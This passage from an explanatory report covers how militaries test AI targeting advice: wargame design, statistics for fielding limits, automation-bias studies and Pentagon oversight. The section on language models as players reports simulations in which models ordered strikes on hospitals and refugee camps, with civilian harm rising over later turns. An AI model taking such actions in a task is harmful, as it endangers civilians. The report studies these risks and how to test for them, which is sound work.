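Captain Adam Sochia estimated that his team needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task at the start of MASH and that a week later, with the tool, it could complete five or six in the same time. Some of that improvement may have come from the week's practice. The operators served as "expert evaluators" while developers sat behind them and changed the tools in response to their comments. This is a sensible way to improve software, but it weakens the test because people who helped design a tool may judge it more kindly and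 use it more skilfully than a unit that first sees it in a crisis.

Henley reports markedly more and better courses of action in the second week but gives no scores. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was still under way and that early trends showed much faster decisions. ExecutiveGov reported in September 2026 that the Air Force had completed its latest DASH event, in which a Space Force officer led a mixed crew and researchers collected data on workload. The article gives no results or event date, and it overlaps so much with Henley's account that it may describe MASH instead.

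### Wargames as experiments

The DASH events scored each plan on its own, and the published accounts mention no thinking enemy. Researchers who want to know whether AI makes a crisis more dangerous need a wargame, in which an opponent reacts.

Traditional wargames can have great influence without showing what caused their outcomes. Proud Prophet, an American wargame played in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear war. Rautenbach (2025) writes in *Play to prevent* that the game shocked its participants and helped move US policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. But nobody replayed it with one thing changed, so it can't show what led the players to nuclear war.

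In experimental wargaming, researchers make the game simple enough to play many times and vary one factor, such as whether players receive AI advice. Suppose two navies face each other after a collision near a disputed island. Teams of five advise one government over three moves of 20 minutes each. Half the teams receive an AI's assessment of what the other navy will do next. The researchers compare how many teams in each group order an attack by the third move.

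Comparing teams with and without AI may not isolate the effect of AI, because the teams with AI also have more information and more to read in the same 20 minutes. If a team attacks after the AI warns that the other navy is about to fire, it might have attacked after the same warning from a person. A third group should therefore get that warning from a human analyst. Some versions of the advice should also urge restraint, because otherwise researchers might attribute the effect of one alarming message to AI in general.

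Rautenbach argues that wargames reflect real behaviour better than surveys because players compete and face the consequences of their earlier choices. Critics mainly object that the samples are too small, that researchers count players when they should count teams, and that people playing a role may not behave as they would in a real crisis.

The first two objections are connected. A team of five that settles on one decision supplies one observation, just as a whole headquarters does. If 30% of teams attack without AI and researchers want to detect a rise to 50% with it, the formula used earlier for wrong labels gives:

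n = 7.84 × [0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5] / 0.2² ≈ 90 teams per group

An experiment with two groups would need 180 teams, or 900 players. With only 20 teams in each group, researchers could reliably detect the effect only if it raised attacks from 30% to about 70%.

Real games with human players show both problems. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research institute RAND, describes a game about a future conflict in East Asia in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. It was a single game, and it was more about machines that act than machines that advise. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play in teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. That is a lot of experts to assemble, but in groups of five they would make only about 43 teams.

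Role-play is a harder problem because adding players doesn't make their choices more realistic. A retired diplomat playing the president knows that nobody will die, and some players attack because they are curious about what the organisers have prepared. If curiosity adds ten percentage points to the attack rate in every group, the rates are too high, but the difference between the groups is still roughly right.

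A wargame is a poor guide to real decisions when role-play changes how people treat an AI's advice. Players may take the AI's recommendation as a hint about what the designers want them to do, and so follow it more than they would in a real crisis. To check for this, researchers can ask each player privately afterwards what they thought the AI was for.

### Language models as players

A language model can play the same crisis a thousand times overnight, so researchers could run many more games with models than with scarce experts. Lamparth and colleagues tested language models as substitutes by giving them the same scenario as the experts. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed significantly on particular actions. The results also depended on which model the researchers used, and on whether it decided for the team directly or first wrote a discussion among imaginary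 players.

Those imaginary discussions were implausibly harmonious. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change its decisions. A study of human judgement cannot use such simulated players, because teams often discover mistakes when their members disagree.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, studied language models themselves by running 90 simulated crises with no human players, 30 for each of three models. In each crisis, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each turn, a country could take up to three actions from a list of 30. Half of the listed actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as railway stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

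| Model | Crises with at least one strike on a civilian target | Such strikes per crisis (95% confidence interval) | Dual-use strikes per crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) | 14.77 |

Drinkall concludes that choosing a model also means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. The difference between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 supports this, although the data don't show a clear difference between GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5. He also set the crises in three regions, and the region made no significant difference to strikes on civilian targets.

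The percentages in the first column depend partly on how many choices each crisis involves. Six countries take three actions on each of 14 turns, which makes 252 choices. A player who picked at random from the list would hit civilian targets 42 times on average, so even LLaMA-3.1 mostly avoided them. But if each country had only a 1.3% chance of ordering such a strike on any turn, about two crises in three would still include at least one. An adviser that a staff consults hundreds of times a day therefore has to be much more reliable each time than one it consults once.

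Drinkall also assigned each dual-use or civilian strike an estimate of civilian casualties, taken from three historical attacks on similar targets. The average estimate rose from 16.5 per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Models may accept more harm as a crisis goes on, but a few extreme choices could also produce this rise. The estimates for the five dual-use targets average 14, while the estimate for a hospital is 210. Adding one hospital strike to 20 average dual-use strikes would raise the mean from 14 to about 23. Drinkall treats the estimates only as a way to compare models.

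He acknowledges that the models may have been more aggressive because half the actions on the list were strikes. The study also has no human baseline, so nobody knows how often officers given the same list would have struck a civilian target. All three models are older. The method is still useful because others can repeat it on the model that a force plans to use.

A simulation that carries out an AI model's orders directly can't measure human reliance on AI, because no person in it receives advice. In a headquarters, an officer might dismiss a proposal to bomb a refugee camp and stop trusting the software for the rest of the day. The same officer might approve a strike on a railway station without asking whether civilians were there. Repeating the simulation would give a more precise estimate of how often the model makes each proposal, but not of how officers would respond.

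A model playing a tired major who receives advice from another model isn't an adequate substitute for a human officer. Its answers reflect what people have written about tired majors, and it isn't under pressure from a superior or a deadline. Before using models in place of people, researchers would have to show, in several different games, that a model reproduces the change that AI advice causes in human teams. Matching the average human decision isn't enough, because a model could do that and still react to advice in the wrong direction.

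Rautenbach cites earlier simulations in which language models escalated nuclear crises, and argues that people's own biases could make such advice more dangerous. That is plausible, but the simulations test only whether models escalate, not how people's biases affect their response to the advice. To test that, researchers could use the worst proposals from runs like Drinkall's as seeded errors in a game with human teams. Some teams would see the railway strike in an AI's plan, others would see it in a human analyst's, and a third group would have no advice. The model runs can easily show what kinds of bad advice a staff might receive and how often.

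### An AI as the enemy

An AI can also play the opponent. Harper (2026) reports in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* that Marine Corps University will hold an online contest between people and an AI-controlled enemy, involving drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The company Strategy Robot built the AI, which adapts its plans during the game. Serving and reserve members of the US armed forces, government civilians and defence contractors could apply until 14 November 2026. The tournament is due to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so it has no results yet.

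The results will show how well this AI plays against people who volunteered for a contest with prizes, who are probably keener and more practised than the average staff. They won't show how people use AI advice, because playing against an AI doesn't involve relying on it. An AI opponent could still help researchers who study advice, since unlike human opponents it can play every team with the same skill at any hour. Its moves would vary, however, because it adapts to each team.

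The tournament does include one form of AI support. After a game, players can ask a language model about their strengths and weaknesses and how to make better decisions. If the organisers keep those conversations, researchers could compare the model's advice with the record of the game and see whether players changed their tactics after good advice, bad advice or both.

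## Using the results for training, design and fielding decisions

A commander who learns that a simulated strike killed bus passengers will probably want to correct someone or something that same afternoon. This usually happens in the after-action review, where participants work out what happened, why, and what to change. The facilitator should reconstruct the decision before revealing who was on the bus, because knowing the outcome can distort what people remember.

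### Reconstructing the decision

Each participant first writes down, alone, what they believed about the target when they acted, which facts they relied on and what they expected to happen. The facilitator then goes through the decision minute by minute, showing each screen as it looked at the time and replaying the radio traffic. At each point the group establishes what the analyst, the targeting officer and the commander knew, what the AI had shown them and why they acted. Junior members speak first so that they don't defer to a colonel's account. The facilitator reveals the ground truth only after the group has a timeline with any remaining disagreements marked on it.

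A team that doesn't wait for the second drone and happens to hit enemy soldiers needs the same review as a team that fails. If staff review only the failures, the lucky teams will believe that their shortcut works.

Individual mistakes can't stay anonymous in an open review, so participants should know about the review before they agree to take part, and nobody should bring individual scores to it.

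### Finding the cause of one mistake

Suppose a three-person targeting cell attacks the bus at 10:17, two minutes after the software nominated it, and the soldiers had left at 09:00. The review turns up something under each of five headings:

| Possible cause | What the review finds | Change to test |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The analyst opened the film of soldiers boarding but didn't check its time | Give other qualified cells the same case |
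| Interface | "91%" meant confidence that this was the bus in the film, and the film's age was two clicks away | Show the film's age and what the percentage refers to |
| Procedure | Nobody had the job of searching the liaison officer's database | Require a search before approval |
| Model | The software keeps nominating a vehicle for hours after soldiers leave it | Make nominations expire after 30 minutes |
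| Command pressure | At 10:05 the commander said, "I don't want to lose another one" | Remove the remark |

All five findings are true, so if the review stopped here, everyone could pick the explanation that suited them. For example, the supplier could blame the analyst, who could in turn blame the screen. Researchers can do better by giving the case to cells that have not seen it and changing one thing at a time.

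Suppose nine of 12 new cells approve the attack under the original conditions. Then the first analyst was not unusually careless, and replacing or retraining that person would achieve little. When the screen shows the film's age, only three of another 12 cells approve. If the display made no difference, a gap this large would occur only about 4% of the time. When the researchers instead remove the commander's remark, eight of 12 approve, one fewer than under the original conditions. The margin of error on that difference is about 36 percentage points, so the remark could still matter a great deal.

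Each change also needs testing in the version where the soldiers are still on board. If seeing the film's age prompts cells to send the second drone and attack once it confirms the target, the new display has improved their judgement. If they simply refuse every nomination based on old film, their judgement has not improved, and the reinforcements reach the bridge.

These three comparisons require 36 cells, or 108 people. Few forces can run reruns of that size for every mistake, so they should save them for serious errors and expensive remedies.

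### Matching the remedy to the cause

If other cells catch the mistake, the people who missed it probably need practice with similar seeded errors. If most cells miss it but catch it once the screen shows the film's age, the designers should change the display. If the procedure has a gap, it needs a second check that uses a separate source and has a named person responsible for it.

When analysts are under pressure from command, the tempo should be slower. A headquarters could cap the number of nominations each analyst handles in an hour, and commanders could stop comparing analysts by how quickly they approve them.

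If the model has problems, the force may need to narrow its use. For example, it could allow nominations only of vehicles that a drone has watched continuously since soldiers boarded. But if the staff have no information that would reveal the software's worst errors, practice will not help them find those errors. The force then has to provide a new source of information, exclude those cases or keep the software out of service.

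### Which remedies reduce over-reliance

*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), a laboratory study of people monitoring automated equipment, found that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following wrong automated advice) but not errors of omission (missing problems the automation didn't flag). Two-person crews were as prone to both errors as people working alone, so adding a second person at the same screen is a weak safeguard.

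Experiencing software failures in training may work better than a lecture. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people diagnose faults in a simulated industrial process with help from software. Participants who had seen the software fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though the training did not eliminate insufficient checking.

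Designers can also make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested screens that asked for a decision first, imposed a wait or showed the advice only on request. Their 199 participants followed wrong advice less often with these screens than with ordinary explanations, but gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. A force that chooses a display by asking operators which one they like could easily choose one that does less to stop them from following wrong advice.

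Bansal, Wu, Zhou and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explaining an AI's answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong.

People may reject good advice from an automated system after seeing it make mistakes. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson, Pomranky and colleagues asked students to look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with help from an automated detector. After seeing the detector make mistakes, students distrusted it even when it was reliable. Telling them why it might err restored their trust, but it also increased their reliance on detectors that did not warrant it.

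None of these experiments tested a trained targeting staff, so they can suggest which remedies to try but not how well those remedies will work in a headquarters.

A remedy that reduces over-reliance can increase the total number of errors. Suppose the software is right on 95 labels in 100, and a blunt warning changes operators' behaviour like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Wrong labels followed | Right labels rejected | Total errors per 100 labels |
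|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 60% of 5 = 3 | 2% of 95 ≈ 2 | 5 |
| After the warning | 20% of 5 = 1 | 8% of 95 ≈ 8 | 9 |

The warning cuts over-reliance by two-thirds but nearly doubles the total number of errors. It may still be worth having if the two errors it prevents would have killed farmers and the six it adds each cause a delay of only a few seconds, but it may not be if those six leave a patrol exposed to gunmen.

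### How training can teach the wrong habit

Instructors often want a demonstration to go smoothly, so they choose clips that the software labels correctly. An operator who sees 200 correct labels in a row learns that checking is a waste of time. If the software then moves to a region where it is right only 80% of the time, that operator will pass along its mistakes.

Training with a very unreliable AI causes the opposite problem. Operators who get 80 figures in 100 right alone will learn to overrule software that gets only 75 right. If they keep that habit with fielded software that gets 95 right, they will still get only about 80 right, no better than without it.

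Frequent errors in an exercise also make trainees look better at catching mistakes than they will be on duty. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images similar to baggage X-rays. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Operators who catch four out of five wrong labels in a session with many errors may do much worse when errors are rare.

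Sessions packed with errors are still useful, because trainees can't learn what an error looks like if they see only one a week. Instructors should tell trainees that the error rate is artificially high, include correct labels on similar clips, and finish with a longer session at the real rate. They should also count rejecting a correct label as a mistake, so that trainees don't learn to reject everything.

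### The Pentagon's 2024 framework

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2024), has developed four frameworks for testing AI. One concerns human-systems integration, which means fitting a system to the people who use it. Applied to the drone software, the four could work as follows:

1. Model: testers run the software on clips without operators and record how often it is wrong, and on what.
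2. Systems integration: they connect it to the real video link and check that each label reaches the right figure on time.
3. Human-systems integration: they define the job and who will do it, then compare operators alone, the software alone and the two together. They measure workload, checking and both kinds of reliance error, change the display or procedure, and test again.
4. Operational use: an ordinary unit works with the finished system in bad weather, with failing links and against an enemy who tries to fool it.

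The CDAO presents the human-systems framework as a guide to what a test strategy should consider, so each programme has to choose its own pass marks. The DoD guidebook on developmental testing, issued in February 2025, says results should inform both the system and the plan for using it. In the bus case, that would mean testing a mandatory database search alongside a new screen.

The framework was still available as guidance on 27 July 2026, when CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* listed it among its resources. It appeared next to questions for programmes, such as whether they monitor performance continuously and have clear signs for when to retire a capability. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, is firmer. It assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled systems. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's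 acquisition university, lists both the 2025 guidebook and the instruction behind the manual, and shows no replacement for either between February 2025 and April 2026.

A document can remain in force but have little effect on a particular programme. According to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy created a board that can waive any testing requirement not written into statute. The strategy also requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, within 30 days of release.

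### Who does the testing now

According to an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, the CDAO issues guidance and the military services and defence agencies carry it out. Since August 2025 the CDAO has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division, whose work includes testing and monitoring, had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Military Times, 2026).

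The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is responsible for independent checks. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut in its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the number had partly recovered to 45 by that September. The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some had finished testing and others had ended, so the drop overstates the loss of scrutiny. But remaining staff told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they were each covering more programmes, often outside their expertise. GAO found a risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but no confirmed case. DOT&E still evaluates weapons and published its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March.

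Much of the testing of generative AI therefore depends on suppliers' own benchmarks, as War on the Rocks argues. It cites 2024 evaluations in the 18th Airborne Corps, in which Maven identified 60% of objects correctly and human analysts 84%. Those are the latest public figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the version used in the Iran war was better. The figures also don't cover how well analysts did with Maven's help.

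*Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) describes a Pentagon request to industry for a testing system that would compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, including on degraded networks. The request was a call for proposals with a March 2026 deadline, so it does not show that such a system exists.

### Setting the limits in advance

US Army Cyber Command already decides whether to field AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Ceder (2026) reports in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* that staff watch agents do routine tasks, and a governance board decides whether each agent may work unsupervised. The command's head said that an agent did in two days work that had taken an officer six months. Ceder gives no error rate that agents must meet, and without one a board could easily approve an agent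 based on its speed.

A force should agree its limits before the first session, when nobody knows which ones the software will miss. For the drone software they might be:

| Measure | Limit for fielding | If the result misses the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful engagements | Below 1% | No fielding until a full retest succeeds |
| Wrong labels followed | Below 15% | Add a second source and test again |
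| Right labels rejected | Below 10% | Change the training and test again |
| Gain over operators alone | Above zero | No fielding |

The result should meet each limit even at the pessimistic end of its confidence interval. If operators follow eight wrong labels out of 100, the true rate could be as high as about 14%, which is acceptable here. If they follow ten, it could be as high as about 16%, and the force should add the second source even though the observed rate is only 10%.

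Commanders and lawyers have to choose the limits, because statistics can't determine how much risk is acceptable. A 1% limit on unlawful engagements doesn't make any of those engagements lawful.

A perfect record in a short test proves less than it seems to. If the true rate of unlawful engagements is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

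p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials, with no unlawful engagement | The true rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A force that commits no unlawful attacks in 60 trials could still commit nearly 50 in 1,000 similar decisions. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials with no unlawful attacks. Each trial has to offer a real opportunity for an unlawful attack, so 300 trials against enemy tanks in an empty desert would not count.

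A clean record in 300 trials is a hard standard even for a good staff. A staff whose true rate of unlawful engagements is 0.5%, half the limit, would meet it only 22% of the time. Planners can allow one unlawful engagement if they raise the number of trials to about 473, but they have to decide this beforehand. They also shouldn't repeat the test until a staff passes, because a staff with a true rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of a clean record on each attempt and about a 40% chance of at least one in ten attempts.

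### Why shared crews and scenarios count for less

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose ten crews do 30 trials each. If the correlation between trials by the same crew is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, so the 300 trials provide about as much information as 77 independent ones. The upper limit on the true rate then rises from 1% to 3.8%. If some crews always act unlawfully in such cases and the rest never do, the 300 trials provide only as much information as ten, and the limit rises to 26%. Researchers can't estimate the correlation from a record with no failures, so they have to take it from earlier studies or try several values.

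Scenarios cause the same problem. If 300 crews all work through the same five cases, the researchers learn a lot about those five, but a sixth case, such as an ambulance carrying a wounded soldier and his rifle, might mislead almost every crew. If the result depended only on the case, five cases without a failure would be compatible with failure in up to 45% of all cases. Researchers should therefore recruit more crews and write more cases before they add repetitions.

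### When to test again

Generative models change every few months, so a single test before fielding soon goes out of date. Repeating the whole test each time is hard to fit into the Pentagon's 30 days. If 75 crews do four trials each and the simulator takes four crews a day, 300 trials take 19 working days, before anyone has analysed the results. A force can instead match the retest to the change:

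| Change | First check | Repeat the test with people if |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Run old and new versions on the same clips | The new version makes new kinds of error |
| New theatre | Run the software on local images | Accuracy falls, or local people and vehicles look different |
| New users | Give them a short session with seeded errors | They miss more errors than the original users |
| Changed rules of engagement | Rescore old decisions under the new rules | The rules change what staff must check or how long they have |

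An update can improve accuracy overall and still introduce mistakes that operators don't expect. Suppose the old version mislabels 50 clips in 1,000 and the new one mislabels 40, including 25 that the old version got right. Operators who have learned that the old version mislabels people carrying shovels at dusk as "armed" may not suspect the new one of making that mistake with, for example, crutches at noon. Results from the old version are a poor guide to how many of the new mistakes operators will catch.

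Several updates that each seem too minor to justify a retest may also add up to a system that differs considerably from the one staff tested. The force should compare each update with the last version tested with people, and set a date for a full retest even if nothing else triggers one.

### Comparing exercises with operational logs

Once the software is in service, its logs can show whether staff behave as they did in the exercise. Evaluators can compare how often staff open the source film, how long they take to approve a nomination and how often they refuse one. If analysts opened the film for 70% of nominations in the exercise but only 25% on operations, their error rate on operations may be higher than the one measured in the exercise.

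Operational logs don't show which decisions were correct, so someone has to check a sample. Suppose an independent team re-examines 200 randomly chosen approvals out of 4,000 and finds six mistakes. The estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 6%. The team should also sample refusals. It should not plant errors in live operations, because a missed one could kill somebody.

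This comparison requires somebody to keep and read the logs. GAO asked ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project, whether their project would have continuous monitoring after deployment. Three did not know, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small share of the 378 AI uses the Pentagon had counted by February.

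### How results grow on the way up

An exercise report often passes through several offices before it reaches the person who decides. Here is how one finding might change on the way:

| Author | Wording |
|---|---|
| Analyst | "No unlawful engagements in 60 trials by 12 crews. The true rate could be 5% or higher." |
| Exercise report | "No unlawful engagements in 60 trials." |
| Commander's briefing | "The exercise found no unlawful engagements." |
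| Minister's speech | "Tests prove that our people use AI lawfully." |

Each author leaves out a detail that the next one would have needed. The change is hard to catch because nobody lies in the first three versions.

Colonel John Ohlund's summary of the DASH experiments has a similar problem. *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting & Attack* (Osborn, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We saw all of the hypotheses turn out to be true." But he had just listed three questions: whether AI is ready, whether industry has usable tools, and how good the AI is. The last can't be true or false. His summary also omits that the published DASH 3 results contain no score for people using the best tool.

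A force can limit the detail lost in briefings by writing the main result as one sentence that nobody may shorten without the analyst's agreement. The sentence should give the number of failures and trials, the highest failure rate consistent with those numbers, who took part, which software version they used and in what conditions. An analyst should also attend the briefing and be allowed to correct the slides.

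Outsiders could also once check official claims about American weapons against the annual reports that DOT&E published. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that the office had taken them off its public website by August 2026. An official said adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American vulnerabilities from the reports. Two members of Congress objected that publication helps get serious faults fixed before they harm troops. Reading the collection on the office's site now requires a Defense Department access card, even for reports that had been public for years.
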